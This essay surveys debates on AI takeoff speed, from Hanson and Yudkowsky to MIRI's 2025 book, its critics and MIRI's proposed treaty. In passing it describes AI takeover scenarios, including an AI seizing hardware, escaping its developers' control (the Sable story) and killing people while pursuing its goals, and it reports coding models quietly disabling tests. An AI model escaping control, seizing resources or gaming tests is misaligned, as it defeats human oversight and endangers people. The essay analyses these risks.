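Hanson expected the next great transition to leave the world economy doubling every week to month. Even one doubling a month would be more than 200 times as fast as today's growth. But he expected this growth to involve a large part of the economy at once, whereas Yudkowsky pictured a small team working on "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed.

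### An optimizer that improves itself

Yudkowsky based his argument on the idea of an optimization process, meaning anything that reliably finds rare good designs among a huge number of bad ones. Randomly shuffling a car's atoms would almost never produce something you could travel in, yet engineers produce cars all the time. Natural selection is also an optimization process, but a much slower one.

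In both cases, the thing that does the improving hardly changes. Evolution turned single cells into cats, but mutation and selection worked in almost the same way throughout, apart from rare changes such as the start of sexual reproduction. Human knowledge has grown enormously since the first farmers, but people still produce it with the same kind of brain. Recursive self-improvement would break this pattern because an AI would also improve its own ability to make improvements.

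In *Hard Takeoff*, one of his posts in the debate, Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. A $100 bond that pays $10 a year leaves you with $600 after fifty years if you keep the interest in a drawer, or about $11,700 if you put it into more bonds at the same rate. Human progress already looks like compound interest, since knowledge helps people find more knowledge. Yudkowsky thought it would be very odd if the curve of progress kept its present shape once the researchers themselves were improving too.

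Yudkowsky expected that an AI too weak to make useful changes to itself would get stuck, as a chimpanzee would if told to redesign its own brain. He expected a stronger one to become more capable very quickly. A steady rise over decades would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength to cancel the feedback from self-improvement, a narrow possibility he called the "soft takeoff keyhole".

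Yudkowsky expected some sudden gains that did not depend on self-improvement. Hominid brains took around five million years to grow about fivefold, whereas an AI might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes by renting computers or breaking into them. He also thought intelligence depended mostly on a few deep insights about architecture, the basic design of a mind, so a system might improve abruptly when its developers found the last missing insight.

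Several readers disputed the keyhole argument. One asked how Yudkowsky could say that nobody could predict the course of a takeoff mathematically and still rule out a gentle one. He answered that you can estimate the size of the gap an asteroid must pass through to hit the Earth without knowing the asteroid's exact path. Another reader pointed out that in the equation for compound interest, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, the rate *m* can take any value, so there is no special value between slow and fast.

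Yudkowsky's reply to the first reader works only if the speed of an AI's growth is equally likely to fall anywhere in an enormous range, which would make a human pace a coincidence. But the same reader pointed out that people would do all the early work on the AI and keep building its parts for some time afterward. Its growth would therefore start at a human pace, and Yudkowsky needed a reason to think it would leave that pace quickly.

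### Thousands of small insights

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, that makes tools for improving its other tools. It keeps its main improvements secret until its costs are low enough for it to suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build tools that would help them build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He understood where computing was going years before nearly everyone else, and he had a skilled team. Yet the tools don't seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and it broke up after he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s.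 Hanson argued that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied that what matters is how quickly the output of a process becomes an input to it. Engelbart's tools helped people share and edit documents but didn't change their brains. An AI that rewrites itself would be different, but that doesn't answer Hanson's point about small insights, because even an AI with full access to its own code might need thousands of them.

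Hanson also looked at the few occasions when growth had suddenly become much faster. In the live debate he discussed three, and argued that the newcomers' advantage over everyone else had shrunk each time:

| Transition | Began about | What happened to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2 million years ago | Humans displaced their rivals, who could hardly trade with them or copy them |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | About half the spread came from farmers taking land, and half from neighbours copying and interbreeding with them |
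| Industry | 200 years ago | Northern Europe gained a great deal of power, but it needed a large economy around it and others could copy it |

Hanson attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily. Competitors also end up closer together when they buy from one another, use the same standards, and compete on quality that depends on many small choices instead of a few crucial ones. These factors suggested to him that the next transition would be less unequal than the appearance of humans. The idea of an AI in a basement overtaking the world reminded him of Captain Nemo, who invents the submarine and much else on an island with a few helpers in the film of *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Sea*.

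Yudkowsky objected that a trend may not continue after its causes have changed, as he had also argued against Kurzweil's use of Moore's law. He thought the only past events comparable to a self-improving AI were the origin of life and the rise of human intelligence. Before the first molecule that copied itself, nothing in the history of the universe would have led an observer to expect animals such as squirrels.

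Hanson asked why anyone should accept that choice of comparisons, and tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against history. He reasoned that if the biggest accelerations come from changes to the optimizer itself, writing and science should explain the rise of farming and industry. But few early farmers could write, and their writing did little to improve farming. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. Yudkowsky said he had never meant to predict growth rates. He argued that a wolf that hunts 20% better but needs 10% more food is a better design, even though the wolf population may shrink as a result.

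Hanson had measurements but no agreed explanation of what had caused the transitions, and Yudkowsky had no way to measure the cause he proposed. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series of growth modes broke down, Hanson gave that a probability of a quarter to a half. The series alone therefore can't justify odds below 1%, which depend much more on Hanson's claim that innovations are numerous and hard to keep to oneself.

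### How much growth, and how fast

At the end of the 2008 debate, Hanson complained that there wasn't much of a core argument to answer. As he understood it, an AI would grow from insignificant to world-conquering in about a week. He guessed that its abilities would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, since the human race is about ten orders of magnitude larger than one person and the AI would start well below a person. No economist's model or historical precedent came close to this. He wrote that many factors usually speed one another up, but the combined result is nearly always ordinary exponential growth.

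Yudkowsky said this wasn't his view. He imagined some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, then a gain of two to six orders of magnitude before it invented molecular nanotechnology, and more after that. He thought a two-year takeoff would support his argument just as well as a one-week takeoff. Hanson replied that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought keeping a secret for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

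Hanson and Yudkowsky also argued about whether AI progress would slow down near the human level. Yudkowsky said that scientists lose time to false leads, pet theories and bathroom breaks, and estimated that an AI without such weaknesses could do the thinking part of science at least a thousand times faster. Hanson answered that seeing a flaw in something doesn't mean knowing how to build it, just as he could see that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

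I. J. Good's argument has the same gap. The visible flaws in human thinking are good evidence that better minds are possible, but they provide little evidence about how much work it takes to build one.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to restate the question so that people could study it like any other investment. He asked how large the returns on cognitive reinvestment are, meaning how much further improvement a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He began with the first man-made self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942.

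When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. Physicists use *k* for the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next round. The reaction keeps growing only if *k* is above 1, as in Yudkowsky's earlier comparison. Enrico Fermi, who led the experiment, had calculated that his pile of uranium and graphite would reach this point between the 56th and 57th layers. His team held the reaction back with rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, then pulled one out a few inches at a time.

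At the end *k* was 1.0006. A quantity that grows by 0.06% a round doubles in about 1,155 rounds, which took two minutes in Fermi's pile. His team shut the reaction down after 28 minutes, or about fourteen doublings. The reaction was this slow only because roughly 0.6% of the neutrons were delayed, coming from the later breakdown of fission products instead of from the fission itself. The prompt neutrons, which come out at once, had a *k* of 0.9946, so the reaction would have died out without the delayed ones. If *k* had been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

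The reactor illustrates why the length of each round, which Ord calls the generation time, matters as well as the size of the returns, though Yudkowsky didn't offer it as evidence about AI. An AI that has to wait for a new chip factory resembles a reactor running on delayed neutrons. One that can rewrite its software or rent existing computers can finish a round much sooner.

He sketched three cases:

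- **The intelligence fizzle, with *k* below 1.** Each further gain costs exponentially more work. Suppose that improvement equals the base-10 logarithm of the work put in. Then 1,000 units of work give an improvement of 3, and adding those 3 units to the work raises it only to 3.0013. Engineers might succeed in building copies of John von Neumann, but the easy discoveries would be gone, and a million copies would achieve only a little more than one.
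- **The intelligence combustion, with *k* slightly above 1.** AI systems take over a growing share of work, and the economy grows faster and faster while remaining a world economy. No single AI contributes more than a tiny part of the progress in computer science. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
- **The intelligence explosion, with *k* far above 1 and short rounds.** One AI improves its own code, gets more hardware, and becomes able to predict how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes molecules to order, uses the results to build molecular machines, and soon has its own nanotechnology.

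The AI in an intelligence explosion would choose its investments by how quickly they produce returns. A return of 0.1% an hour, reinvested, multiplies the original stake more than 6,000 times in a year, so it beats an investment that returns a hundredfold over the same year. Yudkowsky therefore expected an AI to work on its own code before it considered building factories. Unlike the uranium bricks in a nuclear pile, the AI would also look for ways around obstacles.

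One step in his story has since happened in a very different way. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold, a system built only to predict protein structures, did so for many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments. Biologists found it extremely useful, but it didn't lead straight to nanotechnology. Designing working molecular machines is a further problem that may take many experiments to solve.

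### The evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns came from human evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. He argued that if every modest gain in intelligence needed exponentially more hardware, our ancestors' brains would have had to grow far more than that.

He also used an argument from economics. The brain takes about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same thinking with 19%, and extra thinking were worth little, the brain would shrink and use less energy. Similarly, someone whose rooms are already bright enough spends less on lighting after buying efficient bulbs. But brains grew over most of human evolution, so better designs must have made extra brain tissue more valuable.

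Finally, he argued that evolution can't progress for long through tiny improvements. A mutation that raises its bearer's number of surviving offspring by a fraction *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading to the whole species, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so in a population of *N*. In a population of 10,000, a mutation with a 1% advantage has a 2% chance of spreading and takes about 1,800 generations. With a 0.1% advantage, the chance falls to 0.2% and the time rises to about 18,000 generations. If each step towards human intelligence had brought a much smaller benefit than the one before, evolution would have nearly stopped.

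Yudkowsky considered several objections, including that evolution may have put much more pressure on intelligence in later periods, so that steady progress hides rising difficulty. He accepted that the pressure had probably risen, but thought his argument about tiny improvements limited how much difficulty this increase could hide. He also admitted that a small gain in intelligence can bring an outsized number of children if everyone wants to mate with whoever seems cleverest, an advantage that an AI working on its own code does not get.

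A more troubling objection is that humans may owe most of their success to a one-time gain. People can talk and write, so their knowledge accumulates, while most of what a chimpanzee learns is lost when it dies. There are also far more people than chimpanzees. If these differences explain why humans went to the Moon, a better brain may have contributed much less than it seems, and an AI can't repeat the gain from language.

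Yudkowsky doubted that humans were already most of the way past this threshold, because people communicate slowly and in words, whereas AI systems might copy whole skills from one to another. But he conceded that going from no shared knowledge to a little might matter much more than going from a little to a lot, a question nobody has a good way to settle from fossil evidence.

Even if Yudkowsky was right about the fossils, they don't show an intelligence improving itself. Natural selection worked on brains from the outside, and our ancestors' intelligence didn't make them any better at redesigning their own brains. The evidence counts against the idea that gains in intelligence peter out below or near the human level. To argue for an explosion, he still had to assume that an AI's skill at improving AI would rise along with its other abilities, which is close to the proportionality thesis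 that Chalmers had found necessary.

### Why a lead might last

High returns don't automatically put one project ahead. When Yudkowsky wrote, China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could cheaply import knowledge that richer countries had already produced. Early humans kept moving further ahead of chimpanzees because chimpanzees couldn't acquire their genetic improvements.

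Yudkowsky set out the conditions that would favour each outcome. One project is more likely to pull far ahead of the others if there are few projects, if they keep their research secret, and if their systems are too different to exchange improvements. The whole field is more likely to advance together if there are many similar projects and each gains more by selling its improvements than by keeping them to itself. The novelist Stephen King similarly sells his books to hundreds of thousands of readers.

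Faster growth also turns the same head start into a larger lead. If capabilities double once a year, a project that is seven days ahead leads by only about 1%, but if they double every day, it is 128 times as capable as its nearest rival. This is probably the best argument that a very fast takeoff would also be a local one, and Hanson's historical cases don't answer it, because neighbours had plenty of time to copy in all of them. But the argument supports a local takeoff only if the takeoff is already very fast for some other reason.

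Yudkowsky also thought the rest of humanity would be weaker competition than it looks. Most people aren't scientists, and scientists need decades of schooling, sleep every night and explain their ideas to one another in slow speech. Kasparov's 1999 chess win against "the World", a team of thousands who voted on each move, is a good example of how badly people can combine their brainpower. But voting on chess moves is an unusually poor way to combine talent, and no single person could have designed and built a modern computer chip.

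### The exchange over AlphaGo Zero

The argument started again in October 2017, when DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. Unlike earlier versions of DeepMind's Go program, which had studied human games, AlphaGo Zero had only the rules and played against itself, starting with random moves. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

Yudkowsky thought this favoured his side. People had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, and DeepMind got a better program by discarding all of it. The new design was also simpler. Hanson had argued that a powerful AI would need a great deal of accumulated content, but this program did not need it.

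Hanson replied that nobody had doubted that a simple method could be superhuman at one task. Computers have long sorted lists far better than people can, using very simple programs. But he doubted that one small team would find a simple method that worked for nearly everything. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can easily play millions of games against itself, but a doctor or a manager can't learn the job that way.

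Hanson and Yudkowsky were both partly right. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a few ideas can replace a lot of human knowledge, and that a machine can pass the human level very quickly in one field. It does little to show that the leading developer stays ahead, because DeepMind published its method, and within about a year volunteers and other companies had strong programs based on it.

### Christiano's slow takeoff

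In 2008 Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be emulations, detailed copies of particular human brains running on computers. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain copying, which made this part of his case less relevant. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who revisited some of Hanson's arguments in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, became the main defender of gradual change. But he gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

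Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means 100%. The world economy has lately grown by about 3% a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be faster than anything people have lived through. It could still end with a very abrupt step, as long as enormous changes had come first.

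His main argument is that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will probably build one that is slightly worse. That one would already be very valuable, so companies would use it widely and spend heavily on improving it. By the time an AI could do what Yudkowsky feared, it would have to compete with many systems nearly as good.

He also answered the comparison with chimpanzees. Evolution didn't select animals for their ability to do science or build machines. The abilities that let humans do so may have improved suddenly once natural selection began to favor them. AI companies try to make every model useful, so they are less likely to miss large, easy gains. This is a strong reply, although companies can also overlook an approach for years because they don't realize how well it will work.

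In late 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed this at length, partly in a chat room. Yudkowsky doubted that the economy would double in four years beforehand. He expected regulations and old habits to keep early AI out of much of the economy, however capable it was. If he is right, Christiano's definition partly measures how quickly people adopt AI, and output might not double even if the technology improved smoothly.

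Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on, because their views led to similar predictions for the next few years. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, in which each country's best contestants have nine hours to solve six very hard problems. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

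In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that experimental models had done it. Each model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42. Both men had thought this unlikely, but Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability, so someone who had thought them equally reliable should now favour him by only 2 to 1.

The way it happened looks more like the world Christiano expected. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points, one short of gold, though some problems took them up to three days. Then two companies reached the gold standard at the same contest and announced their results within days of each other. Progress in mathematics was faster than either man expected, but it came in steps and was not confined to a single project.

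### Whether anyone has pulled ahead

In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky said that AI projects borrowed little from one another and wrote most of their own code, like species that can't interbreed. This no longer describes the field well. Nearly all the leading language models are based on the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Companies also hire one another's staff, read one another's papers, and train models on text generated by rival models.

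Leads have therefore been short. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about a year passed before a competitor clearly matched it. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model that anyone could download. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have overtaken one another several times since 2024. In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimated that the best downloadable models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average.

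These comparisons cover only released models. A company may be keeping a much better one private, and since 2023 the leading companies have published far less about how they train their models. Secrecy was one of Yudkowsky's conditions for a local takeoff, so the field is now closer to his scenario in that respect, though secrecy hasn't yet given any company a lasting lead.

Neither side clearly won the dispute over insights and content. Hanson had some sympathy for Cyc, a project whose staff typed in facts about the world by hand, and Yudkowsky was right that the ability to learn matters more than a store of facts. But no one has built a model like today's in a basement, because a clever design wasn't enough by itself. Today's models also needed enormous amounts of text, thousands of expensive chips and a long series of small engineering improvements.

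One of the commenters on *Hard Takeoff* foresaw this better than either Hanson or Yudkowsky. He wrote that the code of a working AI would probably be short and already well optimized, while the mind itself would consist of a vast number of learned values, as in a neural network. An AI might then gain little by rewriting its code and find the learned part too complicated to edit, but he thought it could still build a better successor. AI systems now contribute to AI research in a similar way, by helping people write programs and run experiments for the next model. Each new generation still takes months to train, so each round of improvement is slow for now.

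Short leads under these conditions are good evidence for Hanson's view, but they can't show what would happen if the rounds became much shorter. If capabilities double once a year, a project three months ahead is about 19% more capable than its nearest rival. If they doubled every week, the same lead would make it about 8,000 times as capable.

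## What the Machine Intelligence Research Institute came to believe

In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky expected an AI to improve itself so fast that nobody could correct its goals afterwards. MIRI, which he co-founded, still considers such a takeoff fairly likely, but its staff now argue that AI would probably be fatal even without one. MIRI no longer hopes to build a safe superintelligence itself and asks governments to stop anyone from building one.

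### Mathematics for a machine that rewrites itself

After changing its name in 2013, MIRI concentrated on the mathematics of ideal reasoners, which it called agent foundations. Recursive self-improvement raised one of its questions, which was how an AI can be sure that a better version of itself will still pursue the same goals.

Suppose an AI rewrites itself only when it can prove that the new version will act safely. The new version will act on its own proofs, so the old one must prove that whatever the new one proves is true. If both use the same rules of proof, the AI must prove that its own rules never lead to a false conclusion. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, prevents this. If a system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P. A system that could prove this conditional for every statement, including 0 = 1, could therefore prove that 0 = 1. An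 AI of this kind could approve only successors with weaker rules than its own, and each rewrite would weaken them further. MIRI's researchers found ways around parts of the problem but no complete solution.

They also studied uncertainty. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved. It treats the probabilities as market prices and ensures that no trading strategy that can be computed quickly makes unlimited profits from them at limited risk. The method is far too slow to use in practice. Later Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel worked on reasoners that have no hypothesis matching the true state of the world, a likely problem for any machine that has to model a world larger than itself.

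None of this was specifically about neural networks, which then accounted for most of the progress in AI. In 2017 MIRI began a second programme that relied much more on hands-on programming. Its researchers wanted new foundations for AI that didn't depend on gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network by making many small changes to its numbers to reduce its errors. They kept most of this work secret.

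In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then the executive director, wrote that this programme had "largely failed". He said he didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. He and Yudkowsky had lost hope partly because the work was going too slowly given how soon they thought AGI might arrive.

This failure is only weak evidence that nobody can solve the alignment problem of getting an AI's goals to match what people intend. A small team had tried to replace the method the whole industry used, and would probably have failed even if that method could be made safe. But MIRI's leaders had separate reasons to doubt that the method could be made safe, and wrote in the same post that they were also pessimistic about most other groups' proposals.

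### Telling the public

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The post was ostensibly an April Fool's joke (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*), but Yudkowsky plainly meant most of it. He thought it was obvious that humanity wasn't going to solve the alignment problem. He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so that raising the odds from 1:1,000 to 2:1,000 counts for as much as raising them from 1:2 to 1:1. People who thought survival very unlikely could therefore still see a point in improving the odds. Two months later he published a list of more than forty reasons to expect AGI to be fatal.

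In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. Yudkowsky thought it asked for far too little and didn't sign it. In *Time* magazine he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, and wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

The *Time* article brought MIRI's view to a huge audience, but it also did some harm. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism, describes one example in a comment under Bensinger's *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He had tried to persuade a potential donor to fund AI safety, someone rich enough to double all charitable spending on it. The person took the danger seriously, but thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI, which they considered a dumb idea. MacAskill guessed that the article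 was a large part of the reason.

In early 2024, MIRI began to focus mainly on public argument. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that its staff had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop frontier AI development for a very long time. By December, MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" without such a halt. It still supported some alignment research.

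Many people outside MIRI who worry about AI prefer to sound moderate, so that academics, companies and officials will keep talking to them. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully tested messages and might respond to an unambiguous case.

### The argument of the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares made that case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). They first argue that machines can become far more capable than people, since chess and Go programs kept improving past the human level. They then argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone.

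They write that today's AI systems are grown rather than designed. A large language model contains billions or trillions of numbers. Engineers start with random values, and a computer then repeatedly adjusts each number slightly so that the model's output scores better. The engineers understand this procedure, but they can interpret only a small part of the resulting model, and nobody can write a goal directly into it.

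Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI's goals will not be the ones its makers intended, because training rewards behaviour, and many different goals lead to the same behaviour in training. Evolution, for instance, selected people for having descendants, and a liking for sweet food and sex used to serve that end. Those drives have hardly changed, but inventions such as diet soda and contraception now let people satisfy them without serving it. An AI that kept inventing things would keep finding options that nobody had trained it to handle.

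Engineers can inspect and retrain a model, which evolution could not do. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, accepts this but thinks the engineers' fixes only cover up the problem. In his reply to MacAskill, he gives the example of painstakingly built safeguards that fail as soon as users switch to Portuguese.

In *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review for *Asterisk*, Clara Collier is more impressed by the fixes. She points out that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and was almost never openly hostile to them. Max Harms of MIRI answered in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that other chatbots had praised Hitler or fed users' delusions, and that coding models had quietly disabled tests. He and Collier agree that techniques that work on today's models may not work on much more capable ones, so their examples can't show how a superintelligence would behave.

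The next step in the argument is that such an AI would come into conflict with humanity and win. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and control, and people would compete for those resources and be the only ones able to switch the machine off. It would kill people as a side effect of pursuing its goal, not out of hatred. Nobody can say exactly how it would win, but people who couldn't predict Kasparov's moves still knew he would beat them at chess.

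The comparison with chess leaves out starting resources. Even a grandmaster can lose to a club player if he starts without his queen and rooks, and an AI would start in a world where people hold nearly all the resources. In her reply to Harms, Collier similarly doubts that any particular level of intelligence is enough to take over the world, because success also depends on how people and other AI systems respond. The biologists she asked thought that engineering a decisive biological weapon would take many rounds of slow laboratory experiments.

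On the other hand, people are giving AI systems a better starting position. Bensinger recalls years of debate about whether a superintelligence could talk or hack its way out of a sealed computer, the question Yudkowsky had tested with his gatekeeper games. In the end, companies hurried to connect their strongest models to the internet.

Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that there will be no second attempt. Adler, reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates this with the Mars Polar Lander, a probe that NASA lost in 1999. Engineers can only approximate a Mars landing before the probe gets there. Investigators thought the lander had probably mistaken the jolt of its legs unfolding for touchdown and shut off its engines high above the surface. NASA could build another lander, but if the first AI able to defeat humanity has the wrong goals, no one will be left to fix the mistake.

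### Whether the argument needs an explosion

None of these steps mentions speed, and the omission is deliberate. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the book's online supplement, calls it "decently likely" that an AI will improve itself to superintelligence with unprecedented speed. But it says the argument requires only that AI systems keep improving until they surpass people, quickly or slowly.

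They think a sudden rise is likely because small changes can have very large effects. They again use Yudkowsky's examples of the nuclear pile and the human brain, which is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Nobody knows whether AI has a similar threshold, or how close it is.

The supplement also contains a figure that weakens this comparison. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had about 1.5 billion of the adjustable numbers that make up a network, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, from 2023, is 1.8 trillion. That is about a thousandfold increase in four years. The gain in ability was enormous, but it came in stages that people could watch. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would go almost instantly from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein, but Collier observes that it has spent years in between.

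Yudkowsky and Soares included a story about an AI called Sable to show that the danger doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. Its developers let it think for sixteen hours, and in that time it works out how to escape their control. It becomes vastly superintelligent only after it has taken over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares also say it is "a hard call" whether one AI would dominate or many would become vastly superintelligent together. In 2008, Yudkowsky thought a single winner was much more likely.

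Collier nonetheless thinks the argument depends on AI improving suddenly. If it improves gradually, she wrote, developers will have more than one try, because they can learn from systems only slightly weaker than the dangerous one. She complained that the book spends just two sentences on why a fast takeoff is likely.

Harms replied that there is only one real attempt at any speed. He compared this to deflecting an asteroid. Earlier space missions would teach engineers a great deal, but they would still get only one chance to deflect it. Bensinger imagined a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. Eventually the general will have enough soldiers for a coup, and his loyalty up to then is poor evidence of what he will do next.

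The analogy of the general is a good argument against relying on tests, but it assumes that the ruler learns nothing useful along the way. If many generals served him and some of the weaker ones tried coups and failed, he would learn how disloyal generals behave, and could recruit the loyal ones to watch the rest. Harms agrees that a failed takeover by a weaker AI might be informative, but says it wouldn't amount to experience with one strong enough to succeed. Gradual progress therefore makes failing the final test less certain, though it doesn't remove the test.

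Collier similarly narrowed her objection in her reply to Harms. She withdrew her claim that everything in the book depended on an intelligence explosion. She argued instead that the book needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and earlier systems, because it claims that current safety techniques *will* fail, not that they might. She would have agreed with a book claiming that the chance of everyone dying is unacceptably high. A critic in the comments on *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 statement of the danger, similarly thought that its case in effect depended on a very fast takeoff.

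The difference between "will" and "might" is large when an argument has several steps. If someone is 90% sure of each of five steps, given the ones before it, the conclusion is only 59% likely. To be 90% sure of the conclusion, they need to be about 98% sure of each step. Bensinger argued similarly against MacAskill that it seemed hard to be more than 90% confident in all the assumptions that racing ahead would require. The same reasoning applies to MIRI's argument, because although governments can act on less than 90% certainty, MIRI's claim that other safety plans are hopeless requires close to that.

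MacAskill is more optimistic than Collier. He objects that the book skips the most important period, when AI is around the human level. He argues that people could align an AI slightly weaker than themselves, use it to help align a slightly stronger one, and continue in this way, without having to align a superintelligence directly. He puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%, with his own estimate towards the lower end. His best guess is that once AI systems do all AI research, a year will bring three to five years' worth of progress at the current rate. He gives a much larger explosion a 10–20% chance.

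Smaller steps help only if the risk of each step falls faster than the number of steps rises. A chain of ten handovers, each with a 1% risk of disaster, has a total risk of about 10%. If developers divided the same progress into a hundred handovers and the risk of each stayed at 1%, the total would rise to 63%. MacAskill can reasonably expect small steps to be much safer than large ones, since each new system would closely resemble the one before, but he has no measurement of how much safer they would be.

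Bensinger doubts that the helpers would be much use, because an AI too weak to notice that its own goals conflict with people's is probably also too weak to solve alignment. He thinks a slow takeoff is better for humanity only in the way that driving off a 200-foot cliff is better than driving off a 2,000-foot one. He also points out that Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual takeoff, said in 2022 that he might move to a 50% chance of a hard takeoff if he lost his mathematics bet with Yudkowsky, which he then did.

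The exchange also showed how easily the two sides misread each other. Bensinger first accused MacAskill of wanting governments to stand aside and let companies race. MacAskill replied that he wanted ways to slow an intelligence explosion and did not object to governments monitoring computing power. He preferred to try "everything and the kitchen sink", and objected to making a worldwide halt the only plan.

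### The proposed halt

In November 2025 MIRI's governance researchers published a draft treaty that would postpone superintelligence until people know how to make it safe, potentially for decades. The report, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets out fifteen articles. The United States and China would sign first and other countries would join later. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the main terms are:

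- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. Training runs above 10²² need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Further training of an existing model may use at most 10²³.
- Owners of more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000, must move it to monitored sites. Inspectors also track the factories that make such chips.
- Governments restrict research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Narrow uses such as medical diagnosis remain legal.
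- Members may respond to an attempt to build superintelligence with sanctions and, as a last resort, with targeted cyber or military attacks, whether or not the offender has signed.
- A country that wants to leave must give a year's notice.

The training limit is very strict. By 2025, developers had trained about thirty models, beginning with GPT-4, with more than ten times as much computation as the limit allows. Under the limit, people could keep the AI tools they had, but companies couldn't train better ones of the same kind.

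The chip limit fits the training limit well. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and training typically uses less than half of that. Sixteen of them would take about eighteen days to reach the level that needs approval and about five years to reach the forbidden one, so someone who hid a small cluster could do little harm with present methods. But if the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, then after a decade 10²⁴ calculations would achieve as much as 10²⁷ do now. The draft therefore has to restrict research as well as hardware, and research is much harder to inspect than chips are to count.

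The book had suggested a stricter limit of eight top chips. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes such numbers as guesses that need more study.

Collier reported that mainstream AI safety organizations thought such policies couldn't be implemented and would wreck the world economy. Harms replied that forgoing future gains isn't the same as making people poorer. He is right about the difference, though a halt would badly hurt companies that have borrowed and built because they expected those gains. MacAskill worries that if a halt stopped only the leading developers, others would catch up, and more companies would be racing when it ended. This is a serious problem for a partial ban, and MIRI answers that the ban has to be global.

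Enforcement depends on two rival governments. Under the draft, surprise inspections need the unanimous consent of a council that starts with only the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection on its own territory. Both would also keep watching each other with their own intelligence agencies. The year's notice for leaving looks even weaker. The other members would spend that year making sure the departing country couldn't build a superintelligence, but a government that had decided to leave would have little reason to help them.

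Some people who share MIRI's fears dislike the draft for other reasons. In the LessWrong discussion of the report, one critic thought developers could control fairly capable AI systems well enough to learn from them, and considered it a major fault that the agreement would slow this practical work.

MIRI doesn't expect governments to accept the whole plan at once. It suggests that the United States and China begin by tracking their own chips and promising not to attack each other's critical infrastructure with AI, then set up secure channels between officials, and only later negotiate limits. Even these limits would go much further than Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, did in September 2026, when he asked the industry to coordinate its pace.

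### From resisting bans to drafting one

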